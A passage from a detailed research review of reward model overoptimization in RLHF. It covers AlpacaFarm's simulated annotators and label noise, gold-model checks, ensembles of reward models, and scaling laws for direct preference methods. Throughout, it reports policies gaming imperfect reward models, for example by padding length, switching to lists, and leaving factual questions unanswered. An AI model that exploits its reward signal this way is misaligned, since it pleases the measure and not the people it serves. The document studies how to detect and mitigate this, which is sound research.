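A simulated annotator is therefore about as good as one more crowdworker, but adding more of them doesn't bring the result closer to human judgement. The majority votes of four simulated annotators and four people differed on 38% of pairs. The human labels aren't fully independent of the models, because the researchers removed one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

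Labels from people also vary far more than labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differs from the majority vote of the same kind of annotator. The rate was 35% for people, 26% for the pool and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt.

AlpacaFarm therefore adds noise to the training data by flipping 25% of the pool's labels, which raises the rate to 43%. It does this by deciding half of the labels with a coin toss, which gives the wrong label half of the time. Because a coin toss decides half of the labels, training labels also cost half as much as evaluation labels.

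The flips don't change which response wins on average, but they halve every margin. If the pool prefers response A 60% of the time, the noisy labels favor A 55% of the time. Detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy comparisons carry roughly as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

### How well method rankings carry over

For the main validation, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta language model, on 10,000 demonstrations. They then collected human and simulated labels on pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. They trained each method once on each set of labels, and had the same kind of judge compare the results with Davinci003's responses:

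| System | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Win rate, human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred responses) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

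Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results. That figure includes systems they didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which test only the judges. Without them the correlation is 0.94, because the simulated and human rankings of the six systems in the table differ in the order of one pair.

Two of the six systems did not learn from preference data, so the evidence that preference learning in simulation predicts preference learning with people comes from only four methods. Those four ranked in the same order in both settings, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

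A simulation can rank methods correctly and still misjudge a particular policy. The simulated judges scored PPO trained on noisy simulated labels ten points above its starting model, but human judges gave it a win rate of 43%, against 44% for the starting model. With human judges, PPO reached 50% when trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when trained on human labels.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that the noisy pool of simulated annotators is best for comparing methods, while a consistent annotator is best for training a usable model. In overoptimization research, there is also a risk that the rising part of a simulated curve reflects no improvement that people would notice.

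### When the win rate fell

AlpacaFarm's overoptimization experiment used PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with labels from three sources: crowdworkers, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt. It increased the number of PPO steps or the value of n, and plotted win rate against average proxy score.

The win rate rose and then fell with both human labels and the noisy pool. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps in both cases. Best-of-n did best at an n of about 16, which is a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of their ranking with human labels.

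This result shows a human-judged rise and fall in general instruction following, similar to the one Stiennon and colleagues found in summarization. The evidence is weaker for best-of-n than for the overall pattern. The paper lists human win rates of 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these two values alone don't establish a fall.

With human labels, the average response under PPO grew from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps, then shrank to 496 after 200, so increasing length doesn't explain the later decline.

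The researchers then varied the pool and the flips separately, using best-of-n and simulated judges. The table combines these results with the main experiment:

| Source of training labels | Random flips | Win rate under strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | None added | Falls |
| Pool of 13 | 25% | Falls |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 25% | Seems to fall, less strongly than with the pool |
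| Pool of 13 | None | Keeps rising |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | None | Keeps rising |

Random flips therefore caused most of the effect, and variety among annotators added to it. Dubois and colleagues tested flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35% and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced a fall. The match between the noisy pool and human feedback partly results from this tuning, so it is not independent evidence that people's labels contain this kind of noise.

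### What this means for noiseless labels

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 study, where the gold score fell even though the labels had no noise. Noise therefore can't be necessary for overoptimization, and AlpacaFarm's noiseless curves may stop too early to show it. Its reward model starts from the 7-billion-parameter policy, more than twice the size of the largest 2022 proxy, and n goes up to only 1,024 (5.9 nats). The 2022 experiment went up to 60,000, and the gold score peaked later with larger proxies.

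Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse, which would make the peak come earlier. If so, noise may act much like a shortage of data. One could test this by training one reward model on 10,000 noisy labels and another on 2,500 clean ones. If noise matters only because it removes information, the two should overoptimize at about the same point.

With the same number of human labels, the peak would probably come earlier and be lower than the 2022 coefficients imply. A rerun should therefore include at least one condition with noisy labels, especially if engineers will use it to decide when to stop training.

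AlpacaFarm cites Gao and colleagues' 2022 preprint for the idea that overoptimization happens because the proxy is an imperfect estimate of the true reward, and again for policies that exploit a reward model. It doesn't fit the preprint's formulas or discuss how its own labels differ from the preprint's noiseless ones. A later paper can cite AlpacaFarm as human evidence that performance rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a proxy, but not as a replication of the scaling laws.

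### Limits of AlpacaFarm

The human validation is narrow. The paper's methods section describes selecting 16 crowdworkers, but its limitations section refers to 13, and their preferences may not match the wider public's. The instructions are fairly simple and have no follow-up turns, and the researchers' fine-tuned models all started from LLaMA 7B.

AlpacaFarm also assumes access to a language model much stronger than the policy. Academic researchers can usually get one, but a company training a state-of-the-art model can't.

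Training settings don't transfer well either. The best KL penalty strength λ was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, which Dubois and colleagues attribute to a difference in the scale of reward scores. Label flipping may contribute to that difference. With 25% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 75% of the time on average, so a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model never separates two scores by more than log 3 (about 1.1).

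### Gold reward models in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use a gold reward model, mainly because human evaluation is expensive, which is the reason given in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). That paper's gold model is based on Llama 3 8B and was trained on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It then relabeled 30,000 pairs to train proxies of three sizes. UltraFeedback's preferences come from AI feedback, so this gold model imitates another stand-in for human judgement.

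Wolf and colleagues' gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm's researchers trained on human labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had used the same model. Wolf and colleagues justify the choice by pointing out that their proxies are about 44 and 100 times smaller, but a large difference in size doesn't show that the gold model's scores match human judgement.

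Wang and colleagues did more to check their gold score, which averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The two models agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two judges built on Gemma 4, a Google model from a family unrelated to the policies, agreed with the averaged score on 85.4% and 86.4%. The Gemma judges provide better evidence, because the two Skywork models may have learned from the same preference data. None of these checks used new human labels.

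### Shared pretraining

All the models in the 2022 study were based on GPT-3, which raised concern about correlated reward models. Wang and colleagues tested part of this concern by combining policies and proxies from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families.

The researchers trained all their proxies on one pool of comparisons, with equal shares of text from the three families. Otherwise, a proxy might have treated its own family's policy differently just because it had seen more of that policy's text. The Qwen proxies learned faster, reaching 86.6% accuracy on 20,000 pairs when the others reached about 79%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained a set of Qwen proxies on only 3,000 pairs, which brought their accuracy to the same level as the others'.

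Proxies favored policies from their own family. Relative to the gold score, they rated those policies' responses 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. This difference was present before any optimization and barely changed as optimization increased to best-of-256.

Wang and colleagues measured exploitation as the fraction of the gain in proxy score that the gold score didn't match. In reinforcement learning at 4 nats, shared pretraining changed this fraction by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10, which rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The amount of training data mattered much more. At best-of-64, the unmatched fraction fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

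If the stand-in for human judgement gives a related policy a constant bonus, this has little effect on the 2022 curves, because setting the initial policy's average score to zero removes the bonus.

A relationship between the proxy and the gold model could do more harm, but there is less evidence about it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by no more than 0.03, even when only one gold model came from the proxy's own family. Shared pretraining therefore added little to average agreement in this setup. The comparison doesn't show whether related models make the same mistakes on the few responses that strong optimization finds.

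### Signs that a stand-in is too close to the proxy

A useful first check is how often the proxy and the gold model agree before the proxy has learned from any gold labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports agreement for three proxies under the same 5,000-pair protocol:

| Proxy | Training on gold labels | Agreement with the gold model |
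|---|---|---|
| Smaller public reward model | None | 73.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 20,000 pairs | 85.7% |
| Larger public reward model | None | 95.2% |

The larger model's 95.2% agreement is a warning sign. It exceeds the agreement between Wang and colleagues' two gold models, although it was measured on different pairs, which may be easier. A proxy that agrees this often with a gold model whose labels it has never seen may share training data or biases with it. When the two agree this closely, little overoptimization can appear in the gold model's scores, even if people would find the responses worse.

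Average agreement can also mislead in the other direction. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares artificial proxies that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. If the reversed part is 10% of responses, both proxies agree with the gold model on 99% of random pairs, because they misorder a pair only when both responses are in the reversed part.

If a proxy reverses the order of the worst tenth of responses, best-of-n is hardly affected. If it reverses the order of the best tenth, the selected response's average percentile of true quality peaks at about 93 near n = 25, then falls toward 90 as n grows. In the paper's experiments, proxies with errors among the best responses gave acceptable win rates at small KL divergences, but those win rates collapsed at larger ones. Researchers should therefore also measure agreement on pairs in which both responses score highly.

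Wolf and colleagues compare the full distributions of proxy and gold scores for a similar reason. In their runs, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, and average scores alone did not fully capture this change.

The most direct check on the gold model is to have an outside judge, preferably human, compare policies from the start, peak and end of a run. If the gold score rises between two of these points while the human win rate falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the gold model as well as the proxy. At AlpacaFarm's prices, a human evaluation on 805 prompts costs $242, so evaluating all three policies would cost $726. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large reversal but not a slight decline.

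The evaluation prompts also need checking, because they can miss failures. Wang and colleagues tested their final policies on a type of factual question that was rare in the training and evaluation prompts. Llama policies trained against a Llama proxy left 98% of these questions unanswered, up from 21% before reinforcement learning, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. On the regular evaluation prompts, the gold score had leveled off but not fallen.

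## Testing a remedy: reward model ensembles

Researchers also use the gold-reward setup to test remedies for overoptimization. One candidate is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and a rule combines their scores into one. If the models make different errors, a response that one model scores too high should not also get inflated scores from the rest.

In the 2022 forum thread, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better than one with 100 million. Gao had run few such experiments and wasn't very confident. He guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if researchers trained them naively, each on a different split or shuffling of the data, but he thought something more elaborate might work.

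### A near copy of the 2022 experiment

A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They kept the 2022 design but used open models and data:

| | 2022 study | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-3, 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
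| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion |
| Gold model | InstructGPT's, 6 billion | AlpacaFarm's, 7 billion |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 | 46,000 |
| Label noise | None | None or 25% |
| Largest n | 60,000 | 12,500 (8.4 nats) |

The proxies were built on Pythia, a family of open language models, and AlpacaFarm's gold model started from LLaMA, whereas in 2022 the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family. Coste and colleagues also published their code, which makes their version easier to rerun than the 2022 experiments. Best-of-n still takes a lot of compute at this scale, as generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

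Each ensemble usually has five proxies of the same size. They start from the same pretrained model and train on the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. This is close to the naive method Gao had in mind.

The PPO curves may not be directly comparable with the 2022 ones because of how Coste and colleagues estimate the KL divergence on the horizontal axis. They average half the squared log ratio between the trained and initial policies' probabilities, which is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. If the ratio is for whole responses, a policy with a true KL divergence of 20 nats gets an estimate of at least 200. The error is usually smaller if the ratio is for single tokens, but their formula doesn't show which they used.

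### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning k scores, r₁ to r_k, into one reward:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \frac{w}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The worst-case rule uses the lowest score. The variance penalty lowers the reward of responses on which the members disagree, with a weight w that the researchers choose. (They write λ for w, but λ is the strength of the KL penalty in this account.)

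Suppose four members of an ensemble are sound and the fifth has learned to love exclamation marks. The policy can give a good answer or a bad one full of exclamation marks:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exclamation marks | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 | −1.68 |

The bad answer wins under the mean because one very high score outweighs four low ones, but the good answer wins easily under the other two rules.

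The worst-case rule has nothing to tune, but it can undervalue a good response if just one member wrongly gives it a low score. The weight w does need tuning, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A value of w from one paper therefore doesn't carry over to reward models with a different scale.

### Results for best-of-n and PPO

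With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, all three rules beat the average single proxy, with gold scores about 30% higher without label noise and about 75% higher with it (the paper's abstract gives 70% as the maximum). The gold score never started to fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, and it fell under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

These percentages slightly overstate the benefit of ensembles. They compare final scores at the largest n, where single proxies trained on noisy labels are already past their peak, so part of the 75% gain reflects a loss that stopping earlier would have avoided. A percentage gain also depends on the scale's zero point, which is a convention.

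Coste and colleagues also report how often the ensemble's response gets a higher gold score than a single proxy's response to the same prompt. With 25% label noise, the win rates were:

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

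For best-of-n, the mean does nearly as well as the variance penalty, so most of this advantage comes from averaging five models and little from penalizing disagreement. The penalty matters more under PPO, where the mean's win rate was only 50.8% with the smallest proxies and 56.2% with the largest.

Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of λ = 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of quality. A single proxy needed λ = 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since a strong enough penalty stops the policy before it reaches the peak gold score. The ensemble seems to have changed the gold-score curve itself. However, the researchers chose each method's penalty by its final gold score, which a developer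 without a gold model can't do.

They also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of w = 0.1. This supports the intended explanation that a policy optimizing the mean drifts toward responses that only some members overrate, and that the penalty mostly prevents this.

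With λ = 0.01 and 25% label noise, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best when the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Ensembles also helped at 35% label noise and with different amounts of training data. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, while a fifth added little.

### The 2022 trends and the validation loss

In an appendix, Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends of the 2022 study with single proxies. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores under best-of-n, and longer PPO runs led to more overoptimization. They didn't fit the 2022 formulas, so their results support the shape of the curves but don't test the values of α and β.

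The researchers who tested ensembles used 25% label noise in their best-of-n reproduction because overoptimization was hard to see without it at the values of n they could feasibly run. The AlpacaFarm researchers had the same difficulty. A rerun of best-of-n with clean labels and a modest n may therefore find no overoptimization, which would be weak evidence against the 2022 result.

Their results on validation loss fit less well with the 2022 study, in which Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. Coste and colleagues compared several 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seed. The proxies' validation losses varied slightly, and the one with the highest loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, although others with lower losses did.

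Both observations can be true if validation loss predicts average robustness and individual models scatter around that average. The 2022 comparison covered a wide range of model sizes and data amounts, and most of its points were averages over several seeds, which would hide the scatter. The strict form of the 2022 hypothesis still looks wrong, since these proxies had almost equal losses but behaved differently. If a team trains five proxies, the one with the lowest loss may not be the safest to optimize against.

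### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's main weakness is that its members can all make the same mistake. In the exclamation mark example, if all five members give a bad response a score of 2, it beats the good answer under all three rules because there is no disagreement to penalize.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, all at Google, tested how often this matters. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A "finetune ensemble" has five members from the same pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, while a "pretrain ensemble" has five members that each come from a different pretrained model.

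The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with a news article. The first two used human preference data, not labels from a gold model. The researchers judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data.

The 25 models scored about the same on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining chose the same summary as the best of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

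Shared pretraining also hides errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The drop with shared pretraining was therefore 0.25, about half the 0.53 drop with different pretraining. The same problem affects Anthropic's earlier split-data test, because its two reward models had the same pretraining data.

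Ensembles still did better than single reward models. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons on average, as judged by the larger T5 model. Averaging the scores of an ensemble's members raised this to 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. More cautious ways of combining the scores rarely did better than the mean.

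Reinforcement learning put the ensembles under more pressure. For each value of λ, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy for a fixed number of steps, roughly to convergence. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the assistant task, the larger T5 model gave these scores:

| KL penalty λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
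| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the single reward model's score fell first. The finetune ensemble's score fell slightly later, and the pretrain ensemble's improved further before it fell too. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles' scores didn't fall within the range of penalties tested. But PaLM 2's scores showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's, probably because the T5 judge had learned some of the reward models' errors from the same preference data.

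The researchers then looked at what the policies had learned to write, and found five changes that ensembles didn't prevent:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, against roughly 50% of the answers from the policy trained with an ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
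- News summaries got shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

The preference data favored some of these features only slightly. Preferred Reddit summaries, for example, were a little longer than rejected ones. Every reward model in the ensemble learned that preference and extended it to lengths that the data didn't cover. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same way.

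This helps explain why they reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who used AlpacaFarm's gold model. That model was trained on the judgments of crowdworkers who favored longer answers and lists, so it may give a policy a higher score for adding lists. Coste and colleagues' experiment can therefore show that an ensemble removes the proxies' individual errors, but not that it removes errors the proxies share with the gold model.

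### Five small models or one larger model

Coste and colleagues compared an ensemble with one of its own members, not with a single model as large as the whole ensemble, so they didn't answer the question that the forum reader had put to Gao. Their reason was practical, since fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a bigger one. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a larger single model. In the table below, the five smaller models always have more parameters in total than the larger one. The win rates are for the mean, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant task.

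| Task and sizes | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant, 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Assistant, 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

The finetune ensemble scored below the larger model in all four cases, by between 0.3 and nine points. Gao guessed the direction correctly for naive ensembles, but "a lot worse" fits only some of the results. Separate pretraining helped in all four cases. It left a gap of seven points in the first row and less than one point in the next two, and the ensemble was slightly ahead in the last row. But it gives up the cost advantage, because it requires pretraining all five models.

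Researchers have since tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some use one shared network with several output layers, some give each member its own small set of extra weights (LoRA), and some average the weights of several reward models into one. In one comparison, the LoRA ensembles worked better than the separate output layers. Because these methods share more of the network, their members are unlikely to make the independent errors that made pretrain ensembles better.

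### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem of shared errors into a formula. If J reward models have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models would:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can reduce it more than two independent ones would. Under an assumption that rules out heavy-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab also prove that the ensemble overrates the response best-of-n selects by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from a constant for the prompt, where v is the error variance of the ensemble mean. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and n is 12,500, the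 limit is 4.3 for a single model and 1.9 for five independent models. Five models with ρ = 0.5 lower it only to 3.4, so the correlation cancels most of the benefit of having five.

They also prove that nobody can measure a shared error from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 2 points better and the members were right. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality.

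A single outside judge isn't enough for this, because its errors look like errors that all the members share. If the judge underrates a response by 1 point, every member seems to overrate it by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors solve the problem. They suggest pairing different kinds of judges, such as an exact answer checker and a separate language model.

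### Other recent results on reward uncertainty

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on variety alone. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average judgement of four models: itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. Every problem has a known answer, so a flawed gold model can't explain the decline. However, the experiment used only the mean, and a worst-case rule might have done better.

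Wolf and colleagues tested whether ensembles help when developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels, which Coste and colleagues had left open. They combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking the mean or lowest score, or by averaging the models' weights. With every method, a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

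$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

The full formula approaches the mean when λ is very large and the lowest score when λ is close to zero. The variance penalty with w = 1/(2λ) approximates this formula and matches it exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, the approximation can be far off. For the exclamation mark response and λ = 1, the full formula gives 0.22, while the approximation gives −1.68, which is below every member's score.

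The formula doesn't yet settle how to choose w. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, it gives w = 50, 100 times the 0.5 used in their experiments. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate scaling factor and suspect that a freely tuned w makes up for poorly calibrated scores, but they ran no experiments to check. They also point out that five members give a very rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. Reducing that error to 20% would take 51 members. The rough estimate may still be good enough to detect a single member whose score is far from the others.

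Other researchers build uncertainty or caution into the method without training a full ensemble. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the reward model gives a range for each score, calibrated on held-out data, and training gives less weight to uncertain scores. The paper reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. This kind of calibration normally assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, but strong optimization gradually makes that assumption false.

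*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors more directly. Its reward model adds up a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress false cues such as length, and they report substantially less overoptimization. This is promising because a reward model that never learns to reward length doesn't need a second model to correct the error.

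*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares cautious and ordinary best-of-n selection in a simplified model where true scores are normally distributed. The best of n normal draws has a ceiling of about 4.3 standard deviations at n = 12,500. Caution can't raise that ceiling, but it can bring the selected response's true score closer to it.

### What a fair test of a remedy needs

Researchers should compare a new remedy with a single-reward-model baseline that has its own best KL penalty and stopping point, both at each method's peak and at the end of the run. They should choose these settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, a method with more settings to tune has more chances to fit the gold model.

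If the remedy uses several models, the test should also include a plain average of those models and a single model that takes about as much compute to train and run. The average shows whether a more complex rule for combining the models adds anything beyond having more of them. For pretrain ensembles, researchers can start from the 15 T5 checkpoints that Eisenstein and colleagues released.

A test has to optimize far enough for the gold score to fall with a single reward model. Otherwise, a flat curve for the remedy is no evidence that it prevents overoptimization. Coste and colleagues needed label noise to see a clear fall with best-of-n, so a test should include both noisy and clean labels. It should also cover reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its start and a rule that works for best-of-n may fail. For rules that use the lowest score or the variance, researchers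 need to put the members' scores on a common scale for each prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point, so a member whose scores are all 5 points lower on some prompt would set every worst-case score for that prompt, even if it made no unusual errors.

Both the reward models and the policy need several random seeds, because reward models with nearly the same validation loss can differ in how soon they overoptimize. The paper should show each seed's curve, since an average can hide one run that fails badly.

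Finally, the results need to be judged by something other than the gold model. Human comparisons are best for open-ended tasks, and problems with checkable answers are easy to add. Comparing simple counts of length, lists and copied text with the same counts in the preference data takes almost no effort, and would have caught most of the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

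## Applying the curve to direct preference methods

Direct preference methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy can still get worse with more training, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They presented the work at an ICML workshop in July 2024 and then in the main track of NeurIPS 2024.

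### One loss with three penalty functions

These methods start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. Solving it for r gives the reward for which a given policy π is the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels. Researchers can therefore put the policy's own log ratios where a reward model's scores would go. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is g(m), where m is the margin:

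$$m = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) differ in the penalty function g:

| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
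| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at a margin of zero. Under DPO, a wider margin always lowers the loss. Under SLiC, the loss stays flat once the margin reaches 1, and under IPO it rises again once the margin passes a target value.

The strength λ sets how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. With λ = 0.05, a margin of 1 means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes in token probabilities can add up to a factor this large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

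### Why "proxy score" loses its meaning

In the 2022 study, the proxy stays fixed while the policy changes, so researchers can plot the proxy score alongside the gold score. A direct method has only the implicit reward, λ times the log ratio, which changes with every update to the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on fixes for individual reward model biases, treats the implicit reward as the proxy but notes that it exists only after training.

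Even then, the usual plot would be uninformative. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is, by definition, the KL divergence, so the average implicit reward, leaving out c(x), is λ times the KL divergence. Two policies with the same λ and KL divergence get the same proxy score, even if one writes good summaries and the other writes nonsense.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the training loss or the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs could serve instead. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's responses. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no more informative. A developer who watches only these numbers won't notice when the policy starts to get worse.

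Other statistics may be more useful. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) study how a response's probability relates to performance, and report indicators that reliably accompanied a decline in performance under several kinds of regularization.

For direct methods, then, overoptimization has to mean that measured quality falls while the KL divergence keeps rising.

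### The Pythia experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries, then ran DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of λ, for a total of 63 runs. Each run lasted one epoch, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summaries with the dataset's for 256 held-out posts, and the win rate replaced the gold score.

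For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small λ, which lets the policy move far from its starting point, reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs. After that, their win rates fell while the KL divergence continued to rise.

DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same λ and was less prone to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest model. This may be because only IPO penalizes a margin that is too wide. SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches 1, but updates from other pairs can widen it further, and nothing in the loss reduces it again.

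The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. At the same λ, it moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. This fits the 2022 finding that larger proxy reward models withstand more optimization, because in a direct method the policy also supplies the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. In the 2022 study, the two models were separate, and the policy's size hardly affected the KL divergence at the peak.

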